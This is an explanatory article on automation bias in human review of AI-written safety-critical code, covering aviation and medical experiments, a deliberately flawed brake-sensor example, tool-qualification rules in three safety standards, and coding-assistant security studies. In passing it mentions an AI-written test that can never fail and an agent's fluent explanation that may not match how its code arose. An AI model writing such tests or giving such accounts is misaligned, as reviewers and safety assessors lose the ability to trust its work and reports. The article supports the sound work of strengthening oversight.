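# Automation bias in human review of AI-written safety-critical code

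## Code review, AI-written code and automation bias

In code review, someone other than the author reads a code change before it goes into the product. This is the usual safeguard when an AI system has written the code. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Psychologists have studied it in aircraft cockpits since the early 1990s and later in hospitals. A code reviewer who trusts the AI system may approve a fault that they would have caught in a colleague's work. If the code controls a brake or a drug pump, that fault can injure or kill someone.

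Most code review is informal. A programmer submits a pull request (a proposed change to the main body of code), and one or two colleagues read the changed lines on screen, comment and approve the change before anyone merges it. An inspection is a stricter procedure that Michael Fagan developed at IBM in the 1970s. Participants have fixed roles, prepare individually, work through a checklist and record every finding. Safety work tends towards inspection, partly because an outsider may later have to judge from the records whether the review was any good.

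Software is safety-critical when its failure can hurt people. The standards for such software grade it by the harm a failure could do, and this grade, called the integrity level, determines how much evidence of correctness the developer must provide. For cars, ISO 26262 has grades A to D, with D the most demanding. The grade depends on how badly a failure could injure someone, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well a driver could still control the car. For civil aircraft, DO-178C has levels from E (a failure has no effect on safety) to A (a failure could bring the aircraft down). For medical devices, IEC 62304 has classes A to C, with C covering possible death or serious injury. Review is part of the evidence at the higher grades, along with testing, analysis and sometimes tool qualification, which is documented evidence that a team can trust a development tool for a given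 use.

An AI coding assistant suggests code to a programmer who decides what to keep, while an AI coding agent writes and submits whole changes with little human input. This difference affects how many people have understood the code before review starts. The programmer who kept an assistant's suggestion may have understood it, but the reviewer may be the first person to read an agent's code.

### Automation bias, complacency and two kinds of error

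Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe automation bias as a person's growing over-reliance on a system. The person watches the machine and its task less closely and, in severe cases, trusts its recommendation over contrary evidence. This can lead to errors of commission, in which the person accepts something wrong because the machine produced it, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false alarm. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which the person misses a problem the machine did not flag, as when a pilot fails to correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounded.

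Automation bias can cause errors of both commission and omission in code review. A reviewer who approves a faulty function because a capable AI system wrote it makes an error of commission. If the change comes with an AI-written summary of the risky places and the reviewer reads only those, missing a fault elsewhere is an error of omission.

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) point out that a wrong decision made with a machine's help counts as automation bias only if the person could have consulted evidence against the machine. A pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction shows automation bias if the instruments contradict it, but not if no instrument does. They also exclude errors that come from an unreasonable workload. In code review, automation bias may therefore explain a missed defect when the requirement that the code violates is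 in a document available to the reviewer. If nobody wrote the requirement down, or the reviewer had ten minutes for a week's worth of code, the explanation lies with the organisation.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which people never look at the contradicting evidence, from a strong form, in which they see it and follow the machine anyway. Kahn and colleagues describe a case that looks like the strong form. A faulty accounting system at the British Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches. Despite substantial evidence against the system, those who relied on it found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the software was wrong.

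Complacency means insufficient monitoring of an automated system, and researchers disagree about whether it is distinct from automation bias. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, uses the two terms interchangeably but notes that other researchers separate them by their causes. For reviewers, it is convenient to use "complacency" for poor monitoring of the system and "automation bias" for unwarranted acceptance of its output, which poor monitoring often causes.

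### The founding experiments

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment testing whether people with an automated aid watch their instruments less closely than people without one. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) summarised it. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the full design and averages of what appears to be the same experiment.

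Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol over a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid, which announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong directive for another six.

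Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. This is the cleanest result in the experiment because both groups faced identical events and only the presence of the aid differed. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives (about 65%), although the gauge that contradicted the aid was on the same screen. One participant followed none of the wrong directives, and almost a quarter followed all six. These commission errors have no comparison group because students without the aid had no directives to follow, so the 65% shows how common the errors were but not how much the aid increased them.

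The students with the aid nevertheless did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked properly and lost about six on the twelve where it failed. Anyone choosing a tool for its average performance would keep the aid. But a review of safety-critical code exists to catch the machine's errors, and the aided students did worse than the unaided students when the aid was wrong.

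Ignorance of the aid's weaknesses does not explain the errors. The students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so if anything they underrated it. Those who thought it gave wrong directives more often made somewhat fewer errors. But students made more errors the more they believed that the aid made their responses more accurate, and the more they felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges. Reviewers can easily feel relieved of responsibility in the same way for code that has already passed its tests, and a general warning that AI systems make mistakes may not change that feeling.

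Skitka then tested some remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no measurable difference to either kind of error, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each directive or telling students that they must verify every directive. Students who heard an explanation of automation bias and its two kinds of error made 2.59 commission errors out of six, against 3.84 after the ordinary training, but the explanation had no effect on omission errors. The result for pairs should be applied to code review with some caution, because the co-pilot also had to work through a sheet of multiplication problems, a distraction that a second reviewer normally doesn't have. Still, both members of the pair looked at the same aid, much as two reviewers may look at the same confidently worded AI-written description of a change.

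Professional pilots have also shown automation bias. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which an alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, even though they answered in a questionnaire afterwards that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a 1992 study by Mosier and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues recount, 75% of pilots with an automated checklist followed its advice to shut down the wrong engine, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made that mistake.

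### Attention, and the evidence from medicine

The causes of automation bias are less settled than its existence. One explanation is economy of effort: people use the machine's answer as a shortcut instead of searching for information themselves. Another is overtrust, a belief that the machine is better than it is. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also consider attention. They reviewed studies of complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated separately, in terms of the mental processes involved. In their account, complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. They trace automation bias partly to the same source, so the two overlap. A person may neglect the evidence because other work is pressing, without having decided to trust the machine.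 The bias also tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action, as it does when it supplies finished code, than when it only supports the analysis.

Divided attention does not fully explain automation bias, though. A 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found the bias even in people doing a single task, such as reading heart traces or looking for cancer in scans. Mental load mattered more, especially the difficulty of verification. The harder it was to check that the machine was right, the more undue trust people placed in it. This finding is more relevant to code review than the cockpit results are, because reading code is mostly a single task and checking that a function meets all of its requirements is much harder than checking a gauge.

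Medicine supplied much of the later evidence. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, systematically reviewed the research, focusing on healthcare, where clinical decision support systems suggest diagnoses or treatments. Most studies showed better overall performance with these systems, but people often failed to recognise the new errors that the systems introduced. The finding usually quoted from the review is that people who received wrong advice were about 26% more likely to decide wrongly than people working without advice. This is a relative increase, so if 20 doctors in 100 would have erred unaided, about 25 in 100 would err with the bad advice. The effect is far smaller than the gap between 41% and 3% in the flight experiment. This is probably in part because unaided doctors already get many hard cases wrong, whereas few people misread a gauge in its red zone.

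The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a more recent experiment that produced larger effects. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

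| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not come close to removing it. The system was a simulation that was wrong in three cases out of ten after a perfect start, so the size of the drop may not carry over to real products. However, reviewers of AI-written code can also encounter a run of good output followed by bad output.

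None of these people was reading code. A pilot can check a gauge in a second, while a code reviewer has more time but a much harder question to answer, and it is not clear in advance which difference affects the bias more. People can also be biased against a machine's advice. Those who have watched an algorithm make mistakes sometimes reject its advice even when it outperforms them, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. A programmer who has had a bad month with a coding assistant may likewise read its output more sceptically than a colleague's. Experiments with programmers, covered later, are needed to show which tendency prevails among them. The older work does establish that trained people can neglect evidence in front of them when a machine has already supplied an answer, and that telling them to check is a weak remedy.

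### An example: the wheel-speed check

A small invented example makes it easier to see what a reviewer has to catch. An anti-lock brake controller measures the speed of each wheel, and eases the brake pressure when a wheel slows so abruptly that it is about to lock and skid. Before using a reading, the controller has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose that the software receives a new reading every 5 ms and that the written requirements are these:

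- Reject a reading above 300 km/h.
- Reject a reading that differs from the previous one by more than 5 km/h.
- Reject a reading that has not changed for 20 ms.

The third requirement is there to catch a frozen sensor. (The invented sensor is slightly noisy, so a healthy one never repeats the same value for that long, even when the car stands still.) An AI system receives the requirements and produces this function in C:

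```c
#include <stdbool.h>
#include <stdint.h>

#define SPEED_MAX 30000u  /* 300.00 km/h, in units of 0.01 km/h */
#define STEP_MAX    500u  /* largest plausible change in 5 ms   */

/* The control loop calls this every 5 ms.
   Returns true if the controller may use the new reading. */
bool wheel_speed_ok(uint16_t now, uint16_t previous)
{
    uint16_t step;

    if (now > SPEED_MAX) {
        return false;
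    }

    step = (now > previous) ? (uint16_t)(now - previous)
                            : (uint16_t)(previous - now);

    return step <= STEP_MAX;
}
```

The same system supplies four tests, and the function passes all of them:

```c
assert( wheel_speed_ok( 5000u,  4990u)); /* ordinary reading  */
assert(!wheel_speed_ok(30001u, 30000u)); /* above the maximum */
assert(!wheel_speed_ok( 5600u,  5000u)); /* jump upwards      */
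assert(!wheel_speed_ok( 5000u,  5600u)); /* jump downwards    */
```

The code is tidy, with named constants and a sensible comment, but it omits the third requirement. If the sensor freezes at 80 km/h, `now` equals `previous` on every call, so the step is zero and the function accepts the reading for as long as the fault lasts. If the real wheel then locks, the controller still receives a speed of 80 km/h and never eases the brake pressure. The tests do not reveal this because they cover only the two requirements that the function implements.

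As its first line shows, the function receives only two readings, 5 ms apart. It stores nothing between calls, so it cannot determine what happened over 20 ms. A reviewer who looks for the code that meets each requirement in turn will find this within a minute or two. Reading the code from top to bottom and checking each line may well not reveal the problem, because every line is correct.

### Three reasons a fault gets through

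Suppose that a reviewer approves the function. Three quite different things may have gone wrong, and only one of them is automation bias.

The reviewer may have checked the code less carefully because a machine wrote it. Perhaps the last thirty changes from the same system were fine and the tests passed, so the reviewer skimmed the function without opening the requirements. Jovchevski and colleagues would call this the weak form of automation bias. The strong form is also possible, in which the reviewer notices that nothing handles the 20 ms, assumes that the AI system must have had a reason, and approves the change.

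Alternatively, the reviewer may have looked as hard as ever and missed the fault because the code looked right. The software engineering professor Diomidis Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that this is a particular danger with language models, which generate probable text and so write code that looks correct even when it is faulty. Human mistakes come from slips, overload or a misapplied rule, and a second person who thinks differently has a fair chance of spotting them. He adds that people overestimate how well they understand mechanisms. The psychological work he cites concerned objects like sewing machines and can openers, and he suggests that algorithms and program designs may be no different. His essay argues from psychology and contains no measurements on code, and a careful human programmer could certainly have written the same function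 with the same flaw. Still, this explanation doesn't depend on the reviewer trusting machines. A missing requirement leaves no suspicious line in the code, so even a reviewer who thoroughly distrusts AI can read this function three times and find nothing to object to.

The remaining possibility is that no author can explain the intent. When a colleague writes a function, the reviewer can ask how it deals with a frozen sensor, and the colleague will either point to the relevant code or go back and fix it. Spinellis makes a related point that, without AI, a person who does not understand unfamiliar code cannot usually make a non-trivial change to it. A coding agent's change can reach the reviewer without anyone having understood the code. The agent will produce an explanation on request, but nothing guarantees that it matches how the code came about, and a fluent account of why the sensor check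 is complete could make matters worse. Coding assistants fall somewhere in between, since the programmer who accepted a suggestion can answer questions about it, though perhaps only by reading it carefully for the first time.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. Hiding that an AI system wrote the function could help a reviewer who checks machine output less carefully, but it would not help one whom the code itself misled. That reviewer needs a reason to start from the requirements. If the explanation is missing, someone has to write down what the function must do and why before the review begins. An experiment can separate the first two causes by giving the same function to two groups of reviewers, telling one group that a colleague wrote it and the other that an AI system did, and comparing their detection rates (the share of the defects present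 that each reviewer finds). If the rates differ, the label has changed how people review. If both groups miss the frozen sensor equally often, the label made no difference, and blaming automation bias would lead the team to work on the wrong problem.

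## Stating what the human review is relied on to prove

Anyone who runs or judges a review of AI-written code should first write down what the review must prove. Developers of safety-critical systems usually have to make a safety argument, or safety case, which sets out why the system is safe enough for its intended use and gives evidence for each claim. Human review often gets a single line in that argument, such as "a competent engineer reviews all generated code". This could mean that the engineer checks that the code is readable and follows the coding rules, or that the engineer will find any requirement the code generator left out. The second claim is far stronger, and other parts of the argument may depend on it even if nobody has said so.

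The reliance on human review usually comes from the rules for development tools. A faulty compiler can put an error into a brake controller whose source code is perfect, so safety standards require developers to justify their trust in such tools. Qualifying a tool provides that justification, but it is expensive and may not be possible for a language model. But if somebody fully verifies the tool's output, the tool may not need qualification. Human review can therefore be the entire justification for using an unqualified AI code generator. The three main standards allow this in different ways, which affects what the review has to achieve.

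### ISO 26262: confidence that something catches the error

Clause 11 of ISO 26262-8, the part of the car safety standard on supporting processes, classifies each tool by how the team uses it. The *Best Practice Guideline*, published in 2020 by ZVEI, the German electrical manufacturers' association, explains the steps. The team first chooses the tool impact class. TI1 applies if the team can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into the safety-related product nor fail to detect one, and TI2 applies in all other cases. These are the only two classes, as Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* confirms. Some web guides add a third, perhaps through confusion with IEC 61508, which sorts tools into three classes. A generator that writes code for the product is plainly TI2.

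The team then rates tool error detection, which is its confidence that something will prevent or catch the tool's errors. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers everything else. The certification company TÜV SÜD, in TÜV SÜD's *ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools*, describes TD3 as "detection by coincidence". A later step in the process can catch the error just as well as a feature of the tool, so human review counts here. The two ratings together give the tool confidence level:

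| Tool impact | Error detection | Tool confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | Any | TCL1 | None |
| TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 | None |
| TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 | By the methods for TCL2 |
| TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 | By the methods for TCL3 |

The tool confidence level (TCL) is how much confidence the team needs to have in the tool, so a tool at TCL1 may be quite poor, provided the process around it catches its errors.

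ZVEI classifies a C code generator, which translates a design model into code, with and without checks for wrong translations. Without any checks, detection is TD3, so the generator is TCL3 and needs qualification. With full verification of the code by tests, reviews and static analysis (automatic examination of the code without running it), detection is TD1 and no qualification is necessary. The TD1 rating depends on all three methods together, with the required coverage, so it does not support a team that relies mainly on one person reading the code.

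ZVEI also accepts a second generator as a route to TD1. The team compares the two outputs, assuming that the tools are unlikely to fail in the same way. That assumption would need its own justification for two language models, because they may have been trained on much of the same public code and would be given the same ambiguous requirement.

TÜV SÜD recommends listing the ways each use of a tool can go wrong and asking which existing step would catch each one. For AI-written code, the answer depends heavily on the error. The compiler catches every undeclared variable but cannot detect a missing requirement. If a team rates "coding errors" as a single item, it can overlook the ones that are hard to catch.

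At TCL3 the team has four methods of qualification to choose from. For software at ASIL D, the most demanding grade, the standard highly recommends validating the tool or having developed it to a safety standard. It gives a weaker recommendation to experience of past use and to an evaluation of the tool developer's process. All four are awkward for a language model:

- Past use counts only if the purpose, environment and specification of the tool have stayed comparable, and vendors replace their models often.
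- Evaluating the development process means auditing the vendor, and auditing it again for new versions.
- Validation needs a set of tests that matches the uses of the tool, which for a general-purpose code generator are almost unlimited.
- Development to a safety standard was rare even for conventional tools. In 2013 TÜV SÜD knew of no automotive tool that fully complied with ISO 26262.

The recommended methods for TCL2 and TCL3 differ only at ASIL C, so at ASIL D a team that can honestly claim only medium confidence in its reviewers faces the same qualification work as a team with no review at all. This gives the team an incentive to claim TD1 on the strength of the review.

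### DO-178C: whether anyone verifies the output

For civil aircraft, a tool needs qualification under section 12.2 of DO-178C if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires and nobody verifies its output. An AI generator automates the writing of source code, so it meets the first condition, but it needs no qualification if somebody verifies the code. *DO-330 Introduction*, by the consultancy AFuzion, adds that this check has to go through the verification process, so an informal look at a pull request would not be enough.

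If nobody verifies the output, the team has to qualify the tool under DO-330, a companion document with five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the most demanding) to TQL-5 (the least). *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that the level depends on the grade of the software and on one of three criteria, which reflect the harm a tool error could do. An AI code generator falls under Criterion 1 because its output becomes part of the airborne software, so it can insert an error. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, assigns this criterion TQL-1 for Level A software, TQL-2 for Level B, TQL-3 for Level C and TQL-4 for Level D. The circular describes one acceptable way to comply with the regulations and allows others.

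Qualifying a tool at TQL-1 is close to developing it as flight software. DO-330 grew out of the text of DO-178, and the tool's developer has to write requirements, refine them into a design and code, and verify each stage. Nobody builds a language model this way. Its behaviour comes from training, so it has no detailed requirements that a tester could trace into its parts. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, calls qualification under DO-330 "currently not feasible for LLMs". His company sells AI-based assurance software, but this judgement does not obviously help its sales. He concludes that a team using an unqualified model must be able to trace all AI-generated material and track the review status of each piece. Otherwise, the team can't tell which artefacts came from the model, let alone show that somebody verified them.

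An AI system may also do some of the checking. If it checks code against the requirements in place of a human reviewer, and the team claims credit only for that check, Criterion 3 applies and the system needs TQL-5. If the team also uses the result to justify dropping another activity, such as part of the testing, Criterion 2 applies and the level rises to TQL-4 for software at Levels A and B. Pothon explains that Criterion 2 is stricter because a main principle of DO-178C is to pass software through several verification filters, and a Criterion 2 tool in effect removes one of them.

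### IEC 61508: class T3

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it for cars. The rules on tools in IEC 61508 are in clause 7.4.4 of part 3, which EL-Sayed (2024) goes through in *IEC 61508*, a presentation for the certification company UL Solutions. Class T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that can contribute to the executable code. Class T2 tools support testing or verification, so they can miss an error but cannot create one. Class T3 tools, such as optimising compilers, produce output that contributes directly or indirectly to the executable code. An AI code generator belongs in class T3.

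Unlike the tool confidence level in ISO 26262, this class does not depend on later checks, so the generator remains T3 however good the review is. The team needs evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification or documentation, and has to qualify every new version again. If the evidence is unavailable, the clause requires effective measures to control failures that result from the tool's faults. Human review is offered as one of these measures, so the team has to show that it is effective.

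EL-Sayed criticises the current edition for not scaling its requirements for T2 and T3 tools to the safety integrity level (SIL), which the standard grades from 1 to 4. The draft third edition would do so, and would also rate error detection from TD1 (best) to TD3 (worst). In the draft rules he presents, a code-generating tool for SIL 4 software would need the lowest of four grades of qualification with TD1 detection and the highest with TD3. Even TD1 would leave some qualification work at SIL 3 and SIL 4, whereas under ISO 26262 the best detection leaves none. The draft that IEC (2025) circulated puts the rules on confidence in tools into a binding annex, but the third edition is not yet final and the details may change.

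### What the standards require of the review

DO-178C is the most explicit about what a reviewer of source code has to establish. The code must comply with the software architecture and with the low-level requirements (the detailed requirements from which a programmer writes it). It must also be verifiable, accurate, consistent, traceable to the low-level requirements, and in line with the coding standards. Checking compliance and traceability would expose a missing function. A reviewer could meet the other objectives by reading the code alone.

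Annex A of DO-178C marks the objectives that need independence, meaning that someone other than the developer must do the verification. Verifying compliance with the low-level requirements needs independence at Levels A and B but not at Level C, and the objective does not apply at Level D. *Aviation Software*, from the verification-tool vendor LDRA, describes the purpose of independence as removing the biases that developers bring to their own work. A programmer who used a coding assistant is the developer on any sensible reading, so their own check of the suggestions cannot supply the independence. The position is less clear with a coding agent, because DO-178C was written in 2011 on the assumption that there is a human developer. A cautious team would treat whoever instructed the agent as the developer and appoint someone else to review the code.

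Independence of this kind requires separate people but not separate sources of information. Two engineers can satisfy the rule while both relying on the same AI-written summary, as Skitka's pairs of students relied on the same aid.

ISO 26262 varies the type of review with the grade. Part 6 highly recommends inspection of software units for ASIL B to D, but highly recommends the less formal walk-through, in which the author leads colleagues through the code, only for ASIL A. Its formal degrees of independence apply to activities other than code review, such as the functional safety assessment, in which an assessor judges the safety work as a whole. At ASIL D that assessor must be independent of the development team in management, resources and authority to release the product. IEC 61508 also grades the assessor's independence, from an independent person at SIL 1 to an independent organisation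 at SIL 4. In both standards the assessor may look at review records but cannot be assumed to have read the code.

The records have to let an outsider confirm that the review took place and see what it found. Under DO-178C, the verification results identify the item reviewed and record whether it passed. The FAA expects applicants to provide these data on request, along with any other data needed to show that they have met the objectives.

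None of the three standards sets a detection rate for the reviewer. DO-178C describes reviews as a qualitative assessment of correctness, and EL-Sayed describes software assessment in general under IEC 61508 as qualitative too. Engineers can calculate how often a hardware part will fail at random, but a software mistake is there from the start. Model Engineering Solutions' *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods* notes that the car standard's analysis of such systematic failures leaves out their probability.

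The standards rely mainly on evidence about the development process, including review, because few projects can test a program for long enough to show that it rarely fails. If a program fails at random moments, on average once in *T* hours, the probability of seeing at least one failure in *t* hours of running is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*). To be 95% confident that the average is no worse than once in a million hours, a team has to run the program without failure until this probability reaches 0.95 for *T* = 1,000,000. By EL-Sayed's calculation, that takes about three million hours, or more than 340 years on a single unit.

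Teams can claim TD1 in good faith without stating or measuring what share of errors their reviewers find, so teams with very different detection rates can make the same claim. Suppose, with invented figures, that a generator omits a requirement in one function out of 100 and a project contains 1,000 functions, so ten omissions reach the reviewers. Reviewers who find 95% of them would miss one omission in every two such projects on average, while reviewers who find 60% would miss four in each project.

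### The same generator, classified twice

The generator was used to write C functions from written requirements, and it left a required check for a frozen sensor out of the wheel-speed function. If the team has graded that function ASIL D and its only tests are the four that the generator supplied, much depends on the reviewer.

The function passes those tests despite the omission. Seres gives a more extreme example of an AI-written test, which gets its expected value by calling the function under test and so can never fail. Static analysis doesn't flag the omission either, so only the reviewer can catch it.

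If the reviewer reliably finds such omissions, detection is TD1, the generator is TCL1, and the team can use it without qualifying it. If the reviewer finds them only by luck, detection is TD3, the generator is TCL3, and the team has to qualify it by the methods for the highest grade. The table also gives the result for the same function in an aircraft at Level A and in a system under the current edition of IEC 61508.

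| Standard | Reviewer reliably finds the omission | Reviewer finds it only by luck |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, ASIL D | TI2, TD1, TCL1: no qualification | TI2, TD3, TCL3: qualification by validation or development to a safety standard |
| DO-178C, Level A | Output verified: no qualification | Output not really verified: TQL-1 |
| IEC 61508 | T3, with review as the measure that controls the tool's faults | T3, with no effective measure: the team needs evidence that the generator conforms to its specification |

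Under ISO 26262, the team has to judge how likely it is that something catches the error. Under DO-178C, it has to judge whether it verified the output in the prescribed way, and a team that held the review and signed the records could conclude that it had, even with the omission still in the code. The second column of the aviation row therefore describes what the team ought to conclude if it knew how weak its review was, although the required paperwork would not lead it to that conclusion.

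However, a well-run project under any of these standards would be in a better position than the example suggests, because the standards require tests derived from the requirements. A test that feeds the function the same speed for 20 ms would expose the fault. The project relies on the review alone only when the same generator wrote the tests, or when nobody wrote one for the third requirement. A team can considerably reduce its dependence on the reviewer by having a person write the tests from the requirements before anyone sees the generated code.

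### Writing the claim

For the wheel-speed module, a usable claim might read like this:

An engineer who neither instructed the generator nor edited its output compares the code with each written requirement and records the lines that implement it. We rely on this review to find requirements that the generator omitted or implemented wrongly. We rely on static analysis and tests on the target hardware, not on this review, to find timing faults and arithmetic overflow. A second engineer writes the tests from the requirements without seeing the code.

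This wording ties the review to particular failures, so the team can rate detection for each one separately. It also commits the reviewer to starting from the requirements, which would have exposed the missing check. An assessor can disagree with it, but could hardly disagree with "a competent engineer reviews all generated code".

In a car project, the claim belongs in the tool evaluation report, next to the list of tools, their uses, their possible failures and their ratings. In an aircraft project, the team sets out the need for tool qualification in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which goes to the certification authority. In both cases, the team has to revisit the claim when the process changes. ZVEI warns that removing a redundant tool from the chain may invalidate the earlier classification, and the same reasoning applies to changes in human review. If a project adopts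 a coding agent and each reviewer receives three times as much code, the previous year's TD1 rating is no longer justified.

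## Checking code from one's own AI assistant

The programmer who accepts a coding assistant's suggestion is the first person to check it. This check does not count as independent verification, but the later review depends on it. Any fault the programmer catches is one fewer for the reviewer to find, and a programmer who understands the code can explain it to the reviewer.

Researchers have mostly studied this check with security tasks, in which a program can work correctly and still let an attacker in. Four controlled studies compared programming with and without an assistant. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, set short tasks in three programming languages. Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, had students write a shopping-list program. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation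 of Copilot*, set two problems in C. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, set two problems in Java. The assistants were Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code inside the programmer's editor.

| Study | Participants | Assistant | Design | Result with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
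| Perry and colleagues | 47, of whom 85% were students | Codex | 33 people with the assistant and 14 without; five tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | Fewer secure solutions on four of the five tasks |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | Codex | Two groups; eleven functions of one C program | More correct code, at most 10% more severe security bugs |
| Asare and colleagues | 25 students and professionals | Copilot | Each person solved one C problem with the assistant and one without | More secure code on the harder problem only |
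| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Copilot with GPT-4o | Each person solved one Java task with the assistant and one without | Far more working code on the harder task, but no fully secure solution with or without the assistant |

### The early studies

The models that Perry, Sandoval, Asare and their colleagues tested are long out of date, so their fault rates do not apply to today's assistants. The studies still matter because later papers continue to cite them, especially Perry's, as evidence that assistants make code less secure.

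Perry and colleagues gave participants up to two hours and free use of the web. On four tasks, people with Codex wrote secure solutions less often than people without it: 21% against 43% for encrypting text, 3% against 21% for signing a message, 12% against 29% for restricting access to files, and 36% against 50% for adding a record to a database. On the fifth task, a function in C, the people with Codex did slightly better, at 21% against 14%.

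With only 14 people in the comparison group, each counts for about seven percentage points. Pooling the tasks and adjusting for experience and security training, the researchers estimated that Codex roughly halved the odds of a secure solution, which would reduce a 40% chance to about 26%. The p-value was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. None of the estimates for single tasks is significant either after correcting for multiple comparisons. The abstract's claim of "significantly less secure code" therefore rests on separate tests of particular tasks and mistakes, and is weaker than it sounds.

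The same study is the main source for the idea that assistants make people overconfident. On every task, people with Codex rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. On the encryption task, people who wrote insecure code rated its security at 3.5 on average with Codex and 2.0 without it. Within the Codex group, people with secure solutions trusted the assistant less than people with insecure ones (1.5 against 4.0 on the file task). Trust may have led people to check less, or those who knew more about security may have both distrusted the assistant and written better code.

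Some participants trusted faulty code because their tests passed. One received message-signing code with a missing import, added the import, wrote tests that passed, and submitted an insecure solution. Another got a C function from Codex that reserved too little memory for its result and could overflow on large numbers, and that participant's tests caught neither fault. About 87% of the secure solutions differed substantially from anything Codex had suggested, so participants with secure code had usually reworked a suggestion or written their own.

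Sandoval et al. and Asare et al. found little or no harm. In Sandoval's study, students who wrote the shopping-list program with an assistant produced more correct code, with only a small increase in severe security bugs. In Asare's study, which looked for 13 known types of weakness, Copilot improved security on the harder problem and made no significant difference on the easier one.

### Professionals with Copilot

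Mousavi and colleagues gave two tasks to freelance developers with at least a year of Java experience. One was to open an encrypted connection to a server, which requires the program to check that it has reached the right server. The other was to write an application that counts the unread messages in a user's Gmail account through OAuth, which gives a program access to an account without the password. Each developer did one task with Copilot and the other without AI help, and the researchers varied the order. They told everyone beforehand that they would judge the code for security as well as correctness. Two of the researchers then independently checked every program for known misuses and agreed almost completely.

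| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection: working solutions | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Encrypted connection: average time | 26 minutes | 14 minutes |
| OAuth: working solutions | 10 of 22 (45%) | 20 of 22 (91%) |
| OAuth: average time | 62 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Fully secure solutions, either task | 0 | 0 |
| Developers who said their connection code was insecure | 3 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
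| Developers who said their OAuth code was insecure | 5 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nobody in either condition wrote code to check that the name on the server's certificate matched the server, so an attacker with a valid certificate for a different site could have intercepted the connection. Most developers also allowed outdated versions of the encryption protocol or didn't specify a version (19 of 22 without Copilot, 18 with it). All the OAuth programs lacked the same three protections, including the one that stops an attacker from using an intercepted login code. Because nobody wrote a fully secure solution, the study can't show whether Copilot makes one more or less likely. It can only compare individual misuses, and those differences were small and not significant.

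But Copilot doubled the number of working OAuth programs, and every one of them was insecure. Without it, 12 of the 22 developers had no working program at the end, and code that does not run is rarely released. Developers' inability to write working code therefore keeps some insecure programs from release, and the assistant removes much of that barrier. A reviewer would then receive more programs that run and look finished but have the same security gaps.

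The developers rarely asked Copilot about security. Seven mentioned it in a prompt, and five of those had copied a phrase from the task description. One of the other two asked for a security review of the OAuth code, received a list of sensible recommendations and left the task without acting on them. The researchers later returned to 38 saved conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code according to good security practice. Copilot then fixed 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified protocol and 42% of the missing name checks, but it never mentioned the three protections missing from the OAuth programs. Asking explicitly appears to help, but a developer who relies on the assistant's answer learns only about the problems it mentions.

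Few developers recognised that their code was insecure. Across the two tasks, eight of 44 said so without Copilot and three of 44 with it. The difference was not statistically significant, and part of it may come from developers whose OAuth program did not work and who therefore had an obvious reason to doubt that they had solved the task securely.

### Added faults and misplaced confidence

People who cite these studies often conflate the claim that assistants add vulnerabilities to code with the claim that users overrate the code they accept. The evidence for the two claims is quite different.

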